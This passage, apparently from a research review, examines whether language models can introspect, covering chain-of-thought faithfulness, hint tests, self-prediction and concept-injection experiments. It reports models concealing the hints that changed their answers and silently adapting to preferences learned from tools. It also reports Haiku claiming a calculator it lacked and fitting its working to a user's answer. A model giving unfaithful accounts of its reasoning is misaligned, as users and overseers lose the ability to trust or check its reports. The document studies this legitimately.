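A better test used a context with no visible sum. Haiku was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, and it used the same "6 plus 9" features to predict the year as 1995. When the researchers replaced these with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the lookup is real.

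The evidence that Haiku doesn't carry is much weaker, because the method could have missed a carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model does. The imitation also copies Haiku's attention without explaining it.

Other models do hold information about carries. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. But when Dalton tried to switch a carry on or off inside the network, the answer rarely changed as it should have. One method produced the expected answer for 12.5% of 64 pairs of sums in the fully trained model, and another never did. The network may not use the information Dalton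 read, or it may store it in a form that these methods can't alter. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that largely independent circuits process each digit position, and suggests that separate mechanisms handle carries. We can therefore be fairly confident that Haiku's explanation left out one of the model's two routes, but less confident that its claim to have carried the 1 was false.

### The comparison with a person reciting a school method

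Haiku's answer resembles that of an adult who says "I carried the one" because schools teach addition that way, or of the ball catchers who confidently described a method they could not have been using. The comparison is fair, though limited. Haiku's error is an ordinary one and is not evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

An adult who adds 36 and 59 mentally usually takes a few seconds and has to keep the 15 from 6 + 9 in mind, so by Ericsson and Simon's account they should be able to say whether they carried. Someone who added 36 to 60 and subtracted 1 could normally say that too. Haiku, by contrast, produced 95 in one pass, with no written steps to look back on. A closer human parallel is adding 3 and 4, where a sensible person might say they just know the answer.

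The adult has also used the school method many times and can use it again to check. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. If so, its training didn't connect the two, whereas a child who learns to carry learns the words and the steps together.

The example has other limits. The researchers traced how Haiku produced the 95 but not how it produced the explanation, so we don't know whether the explanation used any information from the first computation. They also didn't ask an outsider how Haiku had added the numbers, though an outsider would probably have mentioned carrying. And one sum in one model can't show how often models' explanations are wrong.

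*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the example as an incomplete account and calls such accounts "lossy, not false". That description is generous. Leaving out a shortcut makes an explanation incomplete, but if Haiku did nothing equivalent to carrying, "I carried the 1" is also false.

### When the working comes before the answer

Haiku explained its sum afterwards, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to produce it. A model that writes "carry the 1" in its working may therefore really be using the carry, even if the same phrase would be a poor description of a sum it had done silently. Dalton had Olmo-3 write out its working and then blocked later parts of the computation from using particular statements. In the fully trained model, blocking statements about carries changed what followed more than blocking random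 statements did. Earlier versions of the model also became more accurate when Dalton gave them the final version's working.

The written working can still be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and it did calculate the root of 64, as its working indicated. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

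In the third example, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's working changed to match. The same change did not affect the result when Haiku was taking the square root.

A chain of thought can also leave out a correction. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may wrongly calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have done something it did not write down.

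### Hints in the prompt

Hint tests can reveal the same kind of omission without tracing the model's internal computation. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. When the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions that the hint influenced the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments had the same design, except that they compared two groups of people instead of one model's answers with and without the hint.

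The design goes back to a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by Turpin and colleagues. For one of their hints, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. The models then often answered B to the new question too. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When B was wrong, the models still argued for it in detail.

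A pattern like this is easy to miss, so the models may not have suspected its influence, just as the stocking shoppers did not suspect that position mattered. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used more obvious hints on two models trained to reason at length. The six kinds of hint included a suggested answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Brevity does not explain the omissions, because chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

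Even these rates may have been an improvement, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

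The kind of hint also mattered. The models were least likely to disclose hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and answers that somebody had suggested (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints in metadata and in grading code. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single disclosure rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a different hint.

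Part of the variation comes from the scoring. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates from 69.7% to 82.6%, and their classifications hardly matched on suggested answers. Scoring is difficult partly because a model can mention a hint without admitting to using it. For example, it might write "the professor thinks it's A, but let me check" and then choose A anyway because of the professor.

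Young also ran a keyword search, which found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. The figures don't establish that, because a final answer is usually much shorter and may leave out most of the reasoning for reasons other than suppression. But a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

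### Preferences that arrive through tools

Many current models work as agents that search files, read email and use other tools, so information that influences them may come from outside the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this with 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model could learn whether the person it was helping was liberal or conservative. Either a short summary stated this preference directly, or the model had to infer it from something like a browsing history. The same text came either in the user's message or from a tool.

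The researchers required the chain of thought to state that the model would tailor its answer to the preference, so a passing mention did not count. All 15 models stated this less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference.

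Some of the omissions may be innocent. The researchers counted an answer if it matched the preference and the model had not taken a firm position without the cue. A few of these answers would have matched by chance, just as some of Nisbett and Wilson's students would have named Tide anyway, and in those cases the model had no decision to report. Coincidences could also explain part of the gap, since answers matched the preference in 58% of cases when the user's message stated it directly and 43% when the model had to infer it from a tool's output.

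Telling the models to name their sources did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the model became less open about preferences in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also measured how much an outsider could learn from the reasoning. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether each answer had been adapted to a preference. Seeing only the answers, the judge would correctly rank a random adapted answer above a random unadapted one about 71% to 73% of the time. Showing it the chain of thought as well improved this by only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker judge gained slightly more, and it gained in every condition.

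A model's reasoning can still be useful when it omits a hint. A hint toward option A might lead the model to look more closely at that option and find a good argument for it. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful models are, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. The tests also can't measure faithfulness when a model ignores the hint.

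Anthropic makes a different kind of claim about Claude Opus 4.8, writing that its reasoning is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". A model could meet that standard by following the plan it wrote down, even if it left out why it chose that plan.

### Predicting one's own answers

Hint tests check a model's report against the cause of its answer. Researchers can also ask a model to predict its own answer and compare that prediction with another model's prediction of the same answer. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character. To make the comparison fair, they fine-tuned other models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour.

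The models predicted their own answers better than the outsiders did, which is early evidence of privileged access. This comparison is stricter than asking an untrained model to guess. Unlike the addition example, it also has a clear ground truth, because researchers can ask the model the question and check the second character of its answer.

It is less clear what the models had access to. As Singh and colleagues point out, Binder and colleagues recognised that a model might simulate its own response. If the answer would be "Paris", the model could arrive at "Paris" internally and report its second letter, "a". The English speaker who says "sip" to find out where the tongue goes does much the same thing. Another model with different weights can't run the same simulation, so the model has an advantage in predicting itself, but it doesn't need to know anything about how it chooses its answers.

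Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise another objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A second model may be worse at predicting the first model's behavior because the two differ in training data and habits, even if the first has no special access to itself. A fairer test would use a second model almost identical to the first.

### Asking models about grammar

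Song and colleagues compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers did not train the models to report on themselves.

They gave the models pairs of sentences in which a small change made one of them ungrammatical, as in "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences:

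Direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the second measure, they asked the model about the sentences, for instance which was better English, and calculated how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. They used eight questions and, when a question included both sentences, averaged over the two orders. If a model can introspect, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than they match its twin's.

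The models did well on grammar by both measures, but the two measures often favoured different sentences. Agreement between them was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test for introspection, the researchers used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of its twin or of other closely related models. They predicted those of unrelated models less well, as we would expect from similarity alone. A second experiment, in which models judged which of two words better continued a text, also showed no sign of privileged access.

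This result is more informative than a tie at high accuracy would be, because agreement was low enough that the models could have predicted themselves much better than they predicted their twins.

However, the researchers asked about English but checked the answers against the model's own probabilities. A sentence can be grammatical but improbable, perhaps because it uses rare words, and matching the sentences closely only reduces this problem. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the answers were more accurate about grammar than the probability comparisons were. A large model's answer could therefore be right about English but wrong about its own probabilities. By the information criterion, it would have been better to ask the model which sentence it would be more likely to write.

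This may be one reason the result differs from that of Binder and colleagues, who asked the model about its own output. Fine-tuning may be another, since training also made models better at reporting their fine-tuned preference weights. Song and colleagues found that models don't automatically have this kind of access, which leaves open whether they can learn it.

### Labels taken from a model's own activations

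A ground truth inside the network doesn't guarantee a test of privileged access either. Ji-An and colleagues gave a Llama model sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a baby that one loved or hated her, in an experiment that Singh and colleagues later re-examined. They labelled each sentence according to the model's activations as it read the sentence. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, apparently by consulting its own state.

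But many of the labels matched whether the action was wrong, which anyone could judge from the sentence. When Singh and colleagues made new labels from a direction in the activations that had no such meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label.

A similar problem appeared in a test of whether models can predict how strongly their own knowledge competes with contradictory information in the prompt. Researchers measured this strength from the models' activations and sorted the results into three levels. Gemma 3 predicted the right level for its own knowledge 48% of the time. A simple classifier was right 57% of the time, even though it had no access to the activations and received only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome".

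### Acting on confidence

It may be easier for a model to judge whether its answer is likely to be right than to say how it reached that answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions. The models had to use their confidence without describing it, so they could not succeed by imitating what people write about being unsure.

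In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate first answered 50 questions separately, and the model saw how often the teammate was right. For each new question, the model then chose whether to answer or delegate to the teammate. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the best strategy is to delegate whenever the model's own chance of being right is below 60%, which requires some sense of that chance. Ackerman had already recorded the model's answers to the same questions, and so knew which ones it would get right and how uncertain it was.

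A model could also play well by delegating any question that looks hard, which an outsider could also do. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after allowing for others, in this case the question's subject and estimates of its difficulty. The strongest partial correlations with the decision to delegate were only about 0.3 to 0.5, which account for about a tenth to a quarter of the remaining variation. Newer models tended to do better, but all relied heavily on how hard a question looked, sometimes instead of any internal signal.

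The Second Chance Game tested whether models could predict their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose a different one. The model could do this reliably only by predicting what it would have said, as Binder and colleagues' models may have done. Any change to the prompt can change an answer, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its response had been lost.

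Many models changed their answers somewhat more often after being told they had been wrong, but some could have done this by answering more randomly. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies could not explain. Models that did well in one game did not necessarily do well in the other, so judging whether their answers are right and predicting what they would say seem to be separate abilities.

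Ackerman had no human scores for the Second Chance Game, so we don't know whether people would do better. In the cursor task, people's confidence helped reveal deviations they had missed, which is similarly limited but real access. Ackerman also could not rule out every surface cue, or the possibility that later training had taught the models which topics they were good at. A student who has seen past exam results can use them to decide which questions to skip without feeling unsure about any particular one.

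### What kind of question the models were answering

These tests concern different levels of report, and only some include an outsider:

| Test | What the model had to get right | Level | Did it beat an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining 36 + 59 | How it had added the numbers | Method | Not tested |
| Admitting to a hint | What had changed its answer | Cues used | Not tested |
| Binder and colleagues | A property of its own answer | Outcome | Yes, after training |
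| Song and colleagues | Which sentence it found more probable | Outcome | No, compared with near twins |
| Delegate Game | Whether it would be right | Outcome | Somewhat, after allowing for visible difficulty |

Both positive results are about outcomes, but the grammar experiments show that outcome questions are not always easy. The tests also used different models, tasks and standards of success, so we can't conclude from them that accuracy falls steadily from outcome to method. In a hint test, the hint is in the prompt, so a model can mention it without access to its activations. An outsider shown the question, the hint and the answer might also correctly guess that the hint had mattered.

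A fairer comparison would ask one model questions at each level about the same sums. Researchers could ask how likely its answer was to be right, whether it had estimated the total, and whether it had carried. They could then ask a very similar model the same questions about the first one. The sums should include some that the first model does by an unusual method, because if it always used the school method, it could answer correctly just by reciting that method.

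## Changing the internal state and asking what changed

Researchers could not judge how well Claude 3.5 Haiku had described how it did addition until they had worked out its method. They can skip this step by changing a model's activations and then asking it what changed. They know exactly what they changed and where, and the model can't find the answer in the prompt because the text stays the same.

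### Stimulating the brain during surgery

The nearest human case is electrical stimulation of the brain during awake surgery. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients. Stimulating right parietal areas, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating left parietal areas gave them a strong desire to move their lips and talk. When the researchers increased the current, patients believed they had made these movements, although recordings showed no activity in their muscles. When the researchers instead stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having moved.

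Discover's *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* quotes a 42-year-old man who exclaimed, "My hand, my hand moved," after a stronger electrical pulse. Michel Desmurget suggested that the current had reached areas that simulate how an intended movement should unfold. If so, the man may have accurately reported a state of his brain and been wrong only in believing that his hand had moved.

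This evidence comes from very few people, and illness may have changed how their brains work. One of them had a tumour close to the site of stimulation. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic pulses produced sensations of movement when applied over motor and premotor areas, but not over the parietal area the researchers chose. That area overlapped little with the one Desmurget and colleagues had stimulated, and the pulses were much shorter than their stimulation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

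Patients can also report a state correctly but invent its cause. Fried, Wilson and colleagues (1998), in *Electric current stimulates laughter*, described a teenage girl with epilepsy (AK) who laughed and felt amused when they stimulated part of her brain. The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control* recounts that whenever they asked what was funny, she named whatever she was looking at. "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that," she told them. AK knew she was amused but had no information about the electrode.

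### How concept injection works

Concept injection is the equivalent experiment on a language model. Researchers add a known pattern to the model's activations and ask whether it detects the pattern. Lindsey (2026) tried this on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations from the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". This removes what the prompts have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to bread.

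Suppose the layer had only three activations, with values of 4, 1 and 2 for "bread" and averages of 1, 1 and 3 for the other words. Subtracting the averages would give a pattern for "bread" of 3, 0 and −1. At an injection strength of 2, the researcher would add 6, 0 and −2 to the layer's activations during the test. A real layer has thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model replied. On control trials, Lindsey asked the same question without injecting anything.

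A second model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, said that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a strong injection of "bread", for example, makes a model write about bread whether or not it has noticed anything, and the model could then work out from its own words that something was wrong.

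### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey requires a self-report to meet four criteria before it counts as introspective awareness:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something it does not know |
| Grounding | If the state had been different, the description would have been too | A model correctly says it is a transformer, but only because its training taught it to say so |
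| Internality | The model does not work out the state from its own earlier output | A model notices from its last few sentences that it keeps mentioning bread |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state, and does not just put the state into words | A model with an impulse to say "love" begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" |

Concept injection works well for testing the first two criteria, because the researcher controls the state and can see whether the report changes with it. The rule about the order of the reply addresses the third. The fourth is much harder to test. Lindsey asked the model whether it had an injected thought instead of asking what it was thinking about. A pattern for "bread" pushes a model towards the word "bread", but has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence.

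### What the Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials. That figure is for the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, so it somewhat overstates their typical performance. But the versions Anthropic had released to the public gave no false positives in 100 control trials, so the successes were not lucky guesses by a model that often claims to notice something.

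The models usually failed to detect the injected concept at low injection strengths, while at high strengths the concept took over the reply or the text became garbled. Sometimes a concept affected what a model wrote even though the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", one reply read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Explaining the experiment to the model also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Even successful replies often included details that Lindsey could not check and the model may have made up, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

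In another experiment, similar to the swapped photographs of Johansson, Hall and colleagues, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. This time, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for having thought of it.

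Injecting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer. The model must therefore have been using activations from before the answer to judge whether it had intended the word. This is good evidence that models can use traces of their earlier states, even when nobody has told them to look for anything. Lindsey also fooled the model by changing the trace of its intention, whereas experimenters using photographs change what a person appears to have chosen.

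### Detecting an injection or just saying yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the injections did not increase its "yes" answers. Smaller models can behave differently. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the scores the model gave to "YES" and "NO" before it chose an answer, and counted a detection whenever an injection shifted these scores towards "YES". The strongest injections into the first layer produced detections 97.3% of the time.

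The same injections had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The difference between the "YES" and "NO" scores moved towards "YES" by 3.19 points for the question about injection and by 3.22 points for the factual questions. The apparent detections were therefore no evidence of introspection. The model initially favoured "NO" by 3.96 points, so on average the shift would not have changed its answer.

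Hahami and colleagues then asked where an injection had occurred, a question that a general tendency to say "yes" can't help answer. They showed the model ten sentences and injected a concept into its activations for one of them, testing each position in turn. With the best settings, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected the concept into later layers. A model can fail the obvious test and still have information about the injection that a better question reveals, much as typists knew more about the keyboard than they showed when filling in a blank diagram.

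Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter control questions with two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They worded the questions like the real one but asked, for example, whether a different model had received an injection, whether the model felt as though it had hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In many layers, an injection made the models say that another model had received one as often as it made them say they had, so their reports about themselves are hard to trust in those layers.

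In other layers, the models claimed to detect their own injections more often than they made any of the false claims. Even there, under one setting, Qwen said in 29% of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed about the cow in 16.3%. Some of the "yes" answers to the question about injections probably came from the same tendency to say yes. Researchers would not have found this with the unrelated questions they usually ask.

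### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts and found that the models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the layer where detection was best, but correctly identified the concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed an ordinary, concrete word.

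Several experiments suggest that noticing and naming depend on different processes. Making the model say the injected word earlier in the conversation helped it name the concept much more than it helped it notice an injection. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model replied, Qwen noticed about as many injections as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came up to about 30 words later in the reply than wrong ones. A model that is still receiving the pattern for "bread" while it writes may eventually say "bread" because the pattern pushes it towards the word, without having identified the concept.

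This explanation does not fit the earlier layers as well. When Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept there, stopping the injection before the reply did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept must have remained in the activations for the prompt. They point out that this information could have influenced the reply without the model recognising it, but their experiments do not rule out some recognition.

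They compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent explanations for their own behaviour. AK is perhaps a closer parallel. The stimulation changed how she felt, and she noticed the change and attributed it to something that came easily to mind.

### Disturbances that have no meaning

If the injected pattern has no meaning, it can't push a model towards a particular word. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used two such disturbances on eight open models. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation.

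The researchers disturbed a model's activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Every model reached about 80% accuracy or more at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100%. The disturbance might have made the models pick that sentence whatever the question, so the researchers also asked ordinary questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a range of strengths, the models located the disturbance and still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly.

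When there was only one sentence and no disturbance, no model claimed a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models reported noise at least 95.9% of the time and dropout at least 66% of the time. The disturbances did not make the models say that an English sentence was in French, so a general tendency to say "yes" can't explain these results.

Identifying which disturbance had occurred was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, got better at naming both dropout and noise as the disturbances grew stronger. With the labels "dropout" and "noise", Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout" and correctly identified even the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "masking" and "jitter", it identified the noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla"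 and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

These two models connected a disturbance in their activations with words they had learned from text, although their developers do not report using either disturbance in training. Fornasiere and colleagues say they can't fully explain the result. It is hard to attribute to the disturbance steering the model towards a word, but it comes from only two models in the same family.

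### A large study that found no detection

Ferrara (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, changing part of each model's computation while it worked on ordinary benchmark questions. Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed, how sure it was, where the change was, what kind of thing had changed, and what the change had removed.

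The study compared the answers with three controls. In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same questions but changed nothing. Other trials used random disturbances meant to disrupt the model just as much, to test whether it had detected the particular change or only general damage. The third control was a copy of the model that received only the visible text and served as an outside observer. The last two controls were weaker than planned, since Ferrara fully matched the random disturbances for only one model and used the weakest version of the observer.

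No model could tell real changes from sham ones. Given one trial of each kind, their answers would have identified the real change 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations did contain the information, since a simple classifier that read them detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. After fine-tuning for the task, a model correctly judged all 100 real changes and all 100 sham trials, which shows that it was possible to pass the test.

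One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but was less confident in it when something had. Someone going by its confidence would have picked out the real change about 65% of the time. In Pereira and colleagues' experiment, people steering a cursor were also less confident when the deviation they had missed was larger.

Ferrara's results may differ from the others partly because the studies disturbed the models in different ways and at different layers. Llama 3.1 8B could locate injections only in its first few layers, while one large part of Ferrara's study covered layers 8 to 31. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer at once. Ferrara's finding is therefore good evidence that these models can't report this kind of change, but they may still be able to report other kinds.

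### How a disturbance becomes a report

Models deny having injected thoughts when there are none, so something has to overcome this default "no" before they can report a real one. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for this mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found features in the later layers, which they call gates, that promote the answer "No" and are most active when no thought is injected. Just after the point of injection, many other features respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", and each contributes only a little. If together they suppress the gates enough, the model can say "yes".

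The researchers tested this by changing the features. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. Returning the gates to their normal level during an injection cut detections from 39.5% to 10.1% but had much less effect on naming. When the researchers made the model begin its reply by saying it had detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates suppressed and 46.2% with them back to normal. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing and naming are largely separate.

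The gates seem to develop late in training. Before assistant training, Gemma answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the false positives disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. But Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo could already identify which sentence they had disturbed before any of this later training, a task that does not require the model to decide whether to answer "no".

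Later training may also make models too likely to deny changes they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations that makes Gemma refuse requests, detections at one strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Low scores can therefore partly reflect a failure to report changes that the model detected. By the sensitivity criterion, a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no information about the change.

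Like the features in Haiku, these come from an imitation of the model that may not match it exactly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by studying the model's own attention heads, the small units that carry out attention. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier output to draw on.

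In each of three small models, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the router heads to a different token, the models tended to report that token instead. When they returned the gate heads to their normal state, the models tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still had information about the position.

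The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, but Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The answers also depended on how the researchers labelled the tokens. When the digits were in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an injection can be located. They made a strong injection into one of nine sentences, in the first layer of OLMo 3 32B. Early in training, a simple classifier that read the model's activations identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of the first main stage of development, before any training as an assistant, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even before training,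 when the model's weights were random, the classifier scored 37.2%, well above the 11% expected by chance.

So an injection leaves a trace that travels through the network automatically, and training teaches the model to use it. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from hundreds of labelled examples while the model had none. It also doesn't show that the model uses the same trace as the classifier. But it suggests that locating an injection is an easy task, so a model that succeeds may have no wider ability to inspect its own computation.

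### Introspection or a response to anything unusual

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires two things. The first is privileged access, which here means that the input alone must not be enough to produce the report. Concept injection meets this condition by design. The other is second-order computation, which means that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my normal state has been altered", and that this second-order representation must produce the report.

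A correct report can't show that the second condition is met. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it would not represent that state as its own.

They also object that the usual experiment can't distinguish a model that detects tampering from one that detects anything odd. They therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight", where the wording of the prompt pushes the model towards a concept and nobody touches its activations:

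| Trial | Is the model's state unusual? | Did anyone alter its activations directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Gaslight | Yes | No |

Four open models often classified gaslight trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish between the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to unusual states in general, not specifically to interference. They could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used, because outsiders can't alter those models' activations.

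Zou and colleagues reply that detecting something unusual counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, does not rely on the model's own output, and is not a direct translation of the change into words. Lindsey had also suggested that the models might be detecting anomalies, and allowed that a model might recognise only that a thought was out of place.

The disagreement is partly about how much the word "introspection" should imply. The gaslight trials still show that the models were often wrong about why their state was unusual. AK made the same kind of mistake, and nobody would conclude that she did not know she was amused. But we have other reasons to think she knew, which we don't have for a language model. The gates in Gemma are also hard to distinguish from Singh and colleagues' imaginary rule, since they too let the model answer "yes" once there is enough sign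 of a disturbance. Singh and colleagues nevertheless regard Macar and colleagues' work as a first step towards the evidence they want, which would identify a monitoring process separate from the ordinary computation.

### Detecting a disturbance and describing a skill

Concept injection most resembles the experiments in which a computer secretly tilted a line or rotated a cursor. In both cases, researchers imposed a disturbance of known size and asked about it straight away. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants corrected for the tilt without knowing which way their hand had moved. Llama 3.1 8B also corrects for disturbances to some extent, whether or not it reports them. Hahami and colleagues found that its later layers gradually cancel an injected pattern.

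But Fourneret and Jeannerod asked about a movement that people had practised all their lives, whereas most of these studies used models that had not been trained to handle injected concepts. A ball catcher who feels a shove in the back has not shown that he knows how his gaze moves when he catches. Similarly, a model that detects the injected pattern for "bread" has not shown that it can describe how it adds. Naming the concept is closer to reporting a passing thought, which Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can do, than to describing a method.

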